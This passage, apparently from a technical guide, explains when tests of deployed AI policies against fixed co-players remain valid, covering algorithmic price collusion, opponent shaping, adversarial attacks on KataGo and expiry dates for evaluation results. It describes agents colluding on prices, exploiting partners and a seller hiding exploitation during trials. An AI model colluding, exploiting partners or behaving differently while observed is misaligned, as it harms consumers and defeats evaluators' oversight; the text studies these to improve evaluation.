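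The CMA doubted that this figure would apply to a full release. During the trial, advertisers could move their budgets to the much larger volume of traffic that still had cookies, which they couldn't have done after a full release. Firms could also see which browsers were in the trial. But a full release would have given more firms a reason to adopt the new tools and invest in alternatives, which might have reduced the losses. Google announced in April 2025 that it would keep the cookies, so nobody learned how accurate the estimate was.

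Before the trial, the CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2022) noted that advertisers needed to bid "in good faith" for prices to approximate their true equilibrium. But co-players who know that a trial will influence a decision may have reasons to behave differently. In the pricing example, the rival earns 25 when both firms charge 5 and would earn 23.44 after matching a full release. Because it would gain if the firm abandoned the new policy, it might cut its price more sharply during the trial than it would afterwards, and the trial would then understate how well the policy would do after full release.

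A co-player that expects to profit from the policy has the opposite incentive. Suppose a seller has found a way to exploit a shopping agent. It could earn 1 a month during a three-month trial in which the agent handles 10 percent of purchases, and 10 a month for a year after full release. Exploiting the agent during the trial would earn 3 but put 120 at risk. If early exploitation would lower the chance of release by more than 2.5 percentage points, the seller does better to wait, and no exploitation appears during the trial.

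Longer steps at higher shares make waiting more expensive for the seller. If the trial included nine months at 50 percent, a seller who waited them out would give up 45. The deployer can also keep the end date secret or choose it at random, as Lyu and Xu required for practice games against an adaptive opponent. Even then, a patient seller may not act until the agent handles every purchase, so the deployer should keep the separate markets and the stopping rules after the last step.

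## How each broken condition shows itself

A deployed policy's results can differ from what its test against fixed co-players predicted, even after a careful release. The way they differ often points to the condition that failed.

| What the deployer sees | Likely cause | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Results match the test at first, then drift for months | The horizon was longer than the co-players needed to adapt | An adaptation curve that runs to the horizon |
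| Results drop at once against a new co-player | The policy relied on habits of the tested co-players | Tests with separately trained partners and with a trained best response |
| Results fall gradually while one partner's results rise | The partner is steering what the policy learns | A comparison with a copy of the policy that doesn't learn |
| Results rise and fall in a regular pattern | The co-players have settled into a cycle | Long simulations from several starting points |
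| Results stay poor after the deployer withdraws the policy | The co-players have no reason to return to their old behaviour | A trial withdrawal in a sandbox or a few separate markets |

Most of the studies behind these patterns recorded adaptation but included no case in which a prediction from a test against fixed co-players later failed. They are therefore better evidence that the patterns occur than of how inaccurate such a test would have been.

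### A good start followed by slow drift

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), using price records from every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set prices. They tracked the number of price changes a day, the average size of a change and how quickly the station reacted to a rival. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

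Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as better management. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's support makes adoption more likely but should have little to do with any one station's circumstances.

In postcodes with exactly two stations, margins over the wholesale price didn't detectably change when one station adopted. When both did, the average margin gradually rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent.

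| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Change in the chance of following a rival's price cut within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 points |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | +23 points |

The stations gained from this drift at motorists' expense. A regulator that judged the software by motorists' costs in a six-month trial would have found almost no harm, since only the last change in margins is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But all three changes in how stations followed price cuts are significant, so tracking co-players' reactions can give an earlier warning than tracking the outcome.

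The trial needed to run longer and also to include some markets where every station used the software, not just one. The route planner, which worked well in one car and badly in 300, also needed testing with many users at once.

Margins rose only after a delay, which fits software that gradually learns to avoid price competition. Assad and colleagues point out that software that had failed to learn to compete would have produced high margins at first, then lower ones as it improved. Adopters with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in average margins, which makes better demand forecasting a less likely explanation.

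The evidence is still indirect. The researchers inferred adoption from behaviour and didn't know which algorithms the stations used. Both stations adopted in only about 100 postcodes, and at least one estimate is too large to take literally. After both adopted, the share of days on which the usually more expensive station undercut its rival fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but that share was only about 10 percent in markets without adopters.

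The figures also changed between versions of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, describe a revised method that used four measures and classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters. They report that margins rose almost 40 percent in small markets where every station adopted, while a webinar announcement from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, puts the rise at 30 percent. The abstract of the published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), confirms the main pattern that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted.

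### How learned prices can stay high

Each station could win customers by undercutting the other, so high prices last only if something sustains them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found one such mechanism in a simulated market. Two Q-learning programs set prices. They started with no information about the market and stored only the previous period's prices. Across 1,000 runs, they ended up with an average of 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned over competing firms.

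The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

The result here depends on whether the test freezes the rival's actions or its policy. Undercutting would have looked profitable in a replay of the rival's recorded prices, but a test against its frozen policy would have shown the loss.

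A deployer can use the researchers' method of briefly cutting a price and watching the response. When the researchers forced a small cut, both programs set prices below the reduced price in the next period before raising them again. If prices had just been drifting back to a resting point, they would have risen immediately.

The programs learned slowly. At one typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 19 months at one period a minute, although profits began to rise much earlier. Assad and colleagues consider the delay at petrol stations consistent with this, but nobody has shown that the stations' software learned the same way.

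### Language-model pricing agents

Agents built on language models can reach high prices much sooner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two copies of an open model that were told to value future profits settled within about 200 rounds on prices 22 percent above the competitive level.

Their study also directly compares a frozen co-player with a learning one. They trained Q-learning programs against each other until their strategies stopped changing, then paired one with a language-model agent. After 1,000 rounds, the lower of the two prices was on average 2 percent above the competitive level if the Q-learning program stayed frozen and 8 percent if it kept learning. A frozen test would have understated the price rise, though it would have correctly ruled out anything close to 22 percent. Neither pairing settled, and the learning program also kept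 trying random prices, so the difference may not be due entirely to learning.

A high price can also collapse late. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired a language-model agent with a fast learning program in a market where the cheaper seller gets every sale. The agent held its price high for about 200 periods, while the program stayed one or two price steps below it. The agent then stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell sharply. The program took 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 periods, but an owner who tested the program for only 150 periods would have overestimated its later profits.

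Keppo and colleagues ended each game once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, so their results can't show whether the high prices would have collapsed later.

### Sudden collapse against a new opponent

Calvano and colleagues also matched each trained program with one from another pair. Average profit gain immediately fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The new partners had the same design and kind of training, but each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival.

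A test against a frozen copy of the original partner would have predicted results with that partner well, but not with almost any other. Pairing the program with a few separately trained copies would have revealed the problem in advance. The loss is largest on the first day, which distinguishes this failure from slow adaptation. Adaptation helped here, because the new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

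With language models, the new co-player may even be the same model in a different program. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents the full history of both sellers' prices and asked for a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own results every 25 periods and replied with a set of probabilities over possible prices. Two of these ended up charging close to cost.

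In further experiments, the information an agent received mattered more than the form of its answer. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, although results varied widely across the five runs of each version. An evaluator who has identified the co-player's model therefore still needs to know what information it receives. If results suddenly drop, a recent change to a co-player's software is one possible cause.

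A change in the number of co-players or in their goals can have a similar effect. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. When one of two agents pursued only immediate profit, prices were 10 percent above that level. These were separate markets, so they don't show what happens when a newcomer joins sellers whose behavior has already settled.

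An opponent that searches for weaknesses can cause a more complete failure. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. These opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat them. The most effective attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to respond to the threat to it until too late. KataGo's games against strong conventional players had not revealed this weakness.

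In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three later defences: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks they were built for, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended version.

The choice of co-players was the condition that failed, which can be detected by training a best response to the policy. The result applies best to settings where someone gains from the policy's failure and can practise against it many times.

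### Gradual capture by a partner

Besides reacting to the policy, a more patient co-player can accept a lower payoff now to change what the policy learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of a small language model.

The agents played simple games in episodes of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner updated its weights after every episode to raise its own payoff, and treated the other player as a fixed part of the environment. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to raise its total payoff across them, so it could learn which behaviour in early episodes made its partner easier to exploit in later ones. It also saw a running count of past outcomes.

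The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In chicken, each player either swerves or goes straight, and both do very badly if neither swerves.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

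In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper captured its partner in stages. Both agents cooperated often at first. The shaper then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then lowered it further until it was taking almost all the reward. The partner could have earned at least 1 by defecting every round, but its updates led it to keep cooperating and earn a tenth of that.

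This suggests a simple check for a policy that keeps learning after release. The deployer calculates the payoff the policy could guarantee itself whatever its partners did, and investigates if it earns less. The check would have prompted an investigation in the prisoner's dilemma and in matching pennies, where random play guarantees an average of zero. It would not have done so in chicken, because 1.01 is about what a player gets by always swerving.

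A better check is to run a frozen copy of the released policy alongside the learning one, against the same partner. If only the learning copy's results fall, its own updates are causing the loss. If both fall, the partner has probably found a weakness in the original policy, or something outside has changed. The partner may still steer the frozen copy if the copy adapts within an episode, as Weis and colleagues' extorted agents did.

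Shaping also undermines the earlier error bound, which depends on how far the co-players move and assumes that the policy stays fixed. A shaper might barely change its behaviour while the deployed policy changes a lot, so an evaluator who monitored only the co-players would find nothing wrong.

A partner's influence can benefit the deployed agent. In the stag hunt, 90 percent of the ordinary pairs ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it did best when both agents cooperated, and the other agent's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. A deployer who sees a partner's results rise should therefore check whether its own agent's results are rising too.

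The effect was consistent within these games. Shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma against partners with different initial tendencies to cooperate, and giving an ordinary learner extra information about past play did not reproduce the effect. But the study used one model with about two billion parameters, games with two moves, and partners that retrained after every 20 rounds. Few commercial agents change their weights that often. The researchers did not test against frozen partners, so the payoffs for two ordinary learners are only a rough guide to what a deployer would have expected.

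### Oscillation, noise and outside drift

Co-players can also settle into a cycle. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, 64 percent of runs ended with constant prices, 24 percent alternated between two states and 12 percent repeated a longer cycle. Some of the two-state cycles may have arisen because the programs could choose from only 15 prices, and the price they would otherwise have settled on lay between two of these. The average profit gain was 79 percent in the longer cycles, compared with 86 percent at constant prices.

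Cycles often have a recognisable shape. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* reports that Q-learning sellers can settle into an Edgeworth cycle, in which they undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price. Bichler and colleagues describe a looser pattern when an agent that sees its rival's prices meets one that doesn't. The informed agent sets a high price, the other learns to charge slightly less, and the informed agent then briefly cuts its price to win sales before raising it again. Neither study tested a new policy against a co-player frozen at one point in the cycle, so we don't know how far off such a test would have been.

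An evaluator can distinguish noise from a cycle because, with noise, one reading is little help in predicting the next. If a firm's weekly profit alternates between 25.6 and 24.4, the correlation between each week's profit and the next is close to −1. If the same variation were random, the correlation over 25 weeks would usually lie between −0.4 and 0.4. To detect longer cycles, the evaluator can compare readings two, three or more weeks apart.

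The average and spread of the readings would not reveal the cycle. A firm that checked only every second week would also miss the cycle, because its profit would be 25.6 at each reading. Readings should be several times as frequent as the fastest cycle that co-players could plausibly produce.

The order of the changes also helps distinguish a cycle from random variation. A price that repeatedly drops from 5 to 4 in four equal steps and then jumps back falls four times for every rise, while random variation around a steady level produces about as many rises as falls.

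An outside cause, such as a recession or a seasonal change in demand, would also affect the separate markets from the staged release. If profit swings by the same amount there, the policy is probably not responsible.

After ruling out noise and outside causes, the deployer can hold its policy fixed for a while to test whether the policy is part of the cycle. If the swings die down, the policy and its co-players were reacting to each other. If the swings continue, the co-players are cycling among themselves, and the deployer's best forecast is an average over a full cycle.

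### Effects that outlast the policy

None of these studies withdrew a deployed policy and then followed its co-players, so they don't show how often a deployment causes lasting change. The closest evidence is the forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' market, which had no lasting effect. In 92 percent of runs, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point. But their strategies were fixed by then, and the cut lasted only one period, so the programs could not learn from it.

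In the pricing problem, suppose the rival has fully matched the firm's cut to 3.75, and the firm then goes back to 5. If the rival follows with its time constant of three months, the firm's profit rises from 18.75 to 22.70 after three months and 24.69 after nine. If the rival stays at 3.75, the firm's profit remains at 18.75. Profit is the same in both cases on the day the firm raises its price, so the firm has to wait to tell them apart. It should also compare its profit with that of the separate markets, because a fall in demand could hide a recovery.

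The rival has a good reason to stay at 3.75, because that is its best response to a price of 5 if it faces the same kind of demand. Both firms charging 5 was never an equilibrium, and the rival may not have tried a lower price until the firm's cut prompted it to. A policy can therefore cause a lasting change by disturbing a habit that nobody had a reason to keep, even without a second equilibrium like the one in the stag hunt.

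A firm that wants to be able to reverse its decision should therefore test withdrawing the new price as well as releasing it. Early on, it could stop using the price in a few separate markets and follow them for about three time constants before expanding further.

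## Reaching a verdict and setting an expiry date

An evaluator can use the measurements of speed, footprint and stability to reach one of four verdicts on whether to rely on the frozen test, and for how long.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Accept the frozen result until a date | The tolerated error, the score's sensitivity to co-players' behaviour, the furthest they could move and the fastest rate at which they might adapt |
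| Accept it up to a stated share of use | The tolerated error, the sensitivity, co-players' responses at several shares (some well above the limit), how similarly the copies act, and signs that the tested co-players had settled |
| Replace it with a test against settled responses | A horizon many time constants long, and evidence that co-players will reach one stable equilibrium with the new policy in place |
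| Give no prediction | None. This is what remains when the evidence supports none of the others |

An evaluator must reach the last verdict when co-players could move far enough before the horizon to exceed the tolerated error and there is no evidence of where they will settle. Not knowing the adaptation rate is less serious, because an evaluator who knows where co-players will settle can compare the frozen score with the settled one. If both lead to the same decision, the rate hardly matters. It does matter in the pricing problem, because the frozen score favours the new price and the settled score favours the old one.

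A verdict that the tests don't predict deployed outcomes is not a reason to reject the policy. The deployer can choose a shorter horizon, or release the policy in a few separate markets to collect the missing evidence.

### Working out the date

Suppose the rival will match the firm's whole cut from 5 to 3.75, and closes 2 percent of the remaining gap each day. Its time constant is then 50 days, shorter than the three months assumed earlier. The firm wants its mean profit to stay within 5 percent of the predicted 28.13, so it can tolerate an error of 1.41. Full matching would eventually cause an error of 4.69, and 1.41 is 30 percent of that. By the earlier formula for mean profit, the error reaches the tolerance when

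1 − (1 − exp(−kT))/(kT) = 0.30

The solution is kT = 0.76. With an adaptation rate k of 0.02 a day, the period T is 38 days. Because the formula depends only on kT, doubling the adaptation rate halves the period.

| Share of the gap closed each day | Mean profit stays within 5% for | Each day's profit stays within 5% for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76 days | 36 days |
| 2% | 38 days | 18 days |
| 4% | 19 days | 9 days |

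The evaluator should use the fastest plausible rate and the largest plausible shift. If the rate could be between 1.5 and 3 percent a day, the result should expire after 25 days. If the rate is 2 percent but the rival might go down to its best response of 3.44, the result should expire after 29 days. The period starts when the rival first learns of the new price, which may be when the firm announces it.

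After 38 days, the firm can repeat the frozen test with the rival's price at that time, 4.33. The new prediction is 25.63, and it stays within 5 percent for another 106 days because the rival's price has less adjusting left to do. After a third test, the rest of the rival's adjustment would change profit by only about 1 percent, so it would not be a reason to give that result an expiry date.

A fixed review schedule would not account for these differences. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for approving AI systems in which evidence has a review date and, where needed, a hard expiry date, and an approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on. The default maximum approval periods range from 90 days to a year, depending mainly on the possible harm, but Srivastava describes them as illustrative and has not tested them. Even 90 days is more than twice 38 days, so the firm should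 use the calculated date as the hard expiry date.

The calculation also gives reviewers a reason for the expiry date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers of a safety case ask its developer to justify how long the case remains valid, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For the firm, that behaviour could be a rival's price below 4.59 on day 20, the level it would reach by then at a rate of 2 percent a day.

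### Setting a limit on use

Limiting a policy's use works when its benefit per use stays constant as its share grows but the co-players' reaction increases. For the earlier shopping agent, sellers' higher markups would cancel its advantage of 0.5 per purchase once its share reached 25 percent. If each seller also matched half of any rise in the average markup, and the sandbox had omitted this feedback, the limit would be 12.5 percent, barely above the planned 12 percent.

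That limit protects only the agent's own users. At a 12 percent share without feedback, they gain 0.26 per purchase, but if sellers charge everyone the same markup, each other buyer loses 0.24 per purchase. Per 100 purchases, the users gain about 3 units and the others lose about 21. A deployer whose true objective includes all buyers could not justify the release at any share, because the higher markups always cost buyers as a whole four times as much as the agent saves its users.

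Limiting the price cut to fewer items doesn't prevent a loss either. With the new price on 10 percent of items, the frozen test predicts a mean profit of 25.31, but profit settles at 24.70. Discounting fewer items shrinks both the predicted gain and the actual loss. The error of 0.61 is within 5 percent of the prediction, but it is large enough to turn a small predicted gain into a small loss. A percentage tolerance that is suitable for budgeting can therefore be too loose for choosing a policy.

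### Replacing the frozen test

A policy can sometimes be scored against settled behaviour without simulating the whole population. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how a single language-model agent decides whether to share a post when some of the accounts it follows have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number that had shared. From these responses, they predicted how far each post would spread among 1,000 agents, including the fraction of initial posters at which it would suddenly reach most of the network.

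The predictions worked only when the measurements included how many accounts an agent followed. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Both cases are 20 percent, so measuring the response only by percentage would treat them as identical. The agents had no memory and all used the same small model, so the method is less certain to work for co-players that learn from past encounters.

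### What ends a verdict early

Each verdict should list the changes that would void it before its expiry date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes aviation's rules for certifying software tools, under which a change invalidates the certification unless the applicant shows that it remains valid. The paper proposes the same default for AI governance documents, which would state a time limit, the events that trigger a review and who must start it.

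Srivastava's proposal is less strict. Each record lists the components the evidence depends on and how critical each is. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a small patch requires only a review. The components include the model, prompts, tools and memory of the deployer's own system. For a frozen test, the evaluator would also have to list the main co-players' components.

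A new co-player model can change the equilibrium. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used records of 13 language models playing bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games to calculate how the equilibrium would change if one more model became available. After 43 to 53 percent of these simulated releases, the market rules that had best served a regulator's goal were no longer the best for it.

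Releasing a new model could change players' payoffs even if nobody used it. In one example, two players earned 0.49 and 0.50 under the fairest rules. A new model would have made those rules less fair, so the regulator switched to different ones. Neither player chose the model under the new rules, but their payoffs became 0.52 and 0.46. This effect depends on a regulator that changes the rules. Where the rules are fixed, the evaluator can usually wait until a co-player adopts the model.

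Average prices may not reveal the switch. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language-model sellers, found that mixing different models left the average level of collusion unchanged but affected which seller anchored the price, whether the market settled and who collected the extra profit.

A seller's agent that gains long-term memory can start learning across conversations, and a new tool can also speed up adaptation. If the rival begins to revise its price daily instead of weekly, and each revision still closes the same share of the gap, the 38 days shrink to about 5. Evaluators may not be told about such changes, so they should regularly repeat the fixed questions from the sandbox and compare the answers.

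**More copies.** *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which groups of agents had to agree on one of two words. With one model and one pair of words, individual agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

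*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar dependence in three games where private gain conflicts with the common good. When agents imitated successful strategies in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. In groups of four, welfare stayed much higher in two of them. A verdict should therefore state how many copies of the model it covers, including other companies' agents built on the same model.

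Srivastava's register doesn't account for patches that are harmless individually but add up, and leaves organisations to set a cumulative limit. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) summarises government guidance, including a related recommendation to manage changes so that small modifications don't cascade into larger effects.

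### Separating policy-caused drift from outside drift

A verdict can also expire because conditions change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide the data that a deployed model θ encounters at time t into two parts:

data at time t = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

D(θ) is the distribution that the model brings about, Pₜ is a distribution that the model doesn't affect, and αₜ is the weight of this outside part. Both parts can move the stable point of retraining. With β, γ and ε defined as in the retraining threshold, the stable point moves from one period to the next by at most

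β/(γ − β(1 − αₜ)ε) × (αₜ × distance between Pₜ and Pₜ₊₁ + |αₜ − αₜ₊₁| × C)

where C is an upper limit on the distance between the two parts. Suppose β and γ are 1, ε is 0.5 and the outside part has a weight of 20 percent. If the outside distribution moves by 0.3, the stable point moves by at most 0.10. If the outside weight also rises to 30 percent and C is 1, the limit increases by 0.17. A change in the mix can therefore matter more than drift within the outside group.

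Lee and Zrnic used data on credit-card customers to simulate a lender that repeatedly retrained its model. When the outside group changed at random each round, it kept moving the retraining target, so the lender did better if that group's weight shrank quickly. A large weight worked better when the group stayed fixed, because a steady outside group dampens the feedback between a model and its population.

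The firm can use its separate markets, where the old price still applies, to estimate how much of the shortfall has outside causes. Suppose that on day 15 its profit is 2.0 below the frozen prediction, and profit in the separate markets has fallen by 0.8. If weaker demand reduces profit equally at both prices, the policy accounts for the other 1.2. A rival that closes 2 percent of the gap a day would cause a loss of that size by day 15, so the firm can keep its estimate of the rate. But the outside loss also counts against the tolerated error of 1.41. If that loss began at release, only 0.61 remains for the rival's reaction, and the result expires after about 14 days instead of 38. The firm should repeat the frozen test under current demand.

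If the separate markets had been steady, that would suggest the policy caused the whole shortfall of 2.0. Assuming the rival still stopped at 3.75, it would then be closing about 3.7 percent of the gap a day, and the result would expire after about 21 days. In that case, the firm would need to measure the rival's adaptation again.

A deployer without separate markets can alternate treatments. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that ordinary drift detectors register a change but can't show whether the model caused it. Their method assigns predictions to groups in a fixed pattern, regardless of what the model would predict, and swaps the assignments after a set period. If certain kinds of cases become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably influencing the data.

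Longer periods between swaps made this influence easier to detect. When there was no influence, the method falsely detected it in up to 20 percent of runs. The method also requires giving some people arbitrary predictions, which would be hard to justify for loans or medical care.

### What the Singapore report asks for

International guidance supports repeated testing but lets deployers set the limits. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report's companion sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and three of them apply directly to tests against fixed co-players.

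Under validated deployment, evaluators match the release criteria to an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. The report says approval can't be a single decision and calls for reassessing the agent while it operates. It also recommends that outside evaluators test agents in dynamic, realistic environments.

Under the principle of multi-agent stability, deployers should test agents together even when each has passed its own evaluation, because interactions can cause failures such as feedback loops and errors that spread from one agent to another. According to the report, commercial secrecy can make such tests difficult to arrange for agents from different companies.

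Runtime assurance means checking that an agent still has the properties that evaluators validated as its inputs and surroundings change. The practical advice is mostly about the agent itself, such as saving copies of its memory so that developers can restore an earlier state, and monitoring it without relying on its own reports. A pricing agent could pass all these checks while its rival cut prices, so the deployer also has to monitor the co-players.

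These passages give no numerical thresholds for how slowly co-players must adapt, how small a policy's footprint must be or how stable an equilibrium must be. The report leaves deployers to set thresholds for intervention according to their circumstances. The firm with a 5 percent tolerance, for example, could set its threshold at a rival closing 2 percent of the gap a day, because the 38-day limit would be too long for any faster rival.
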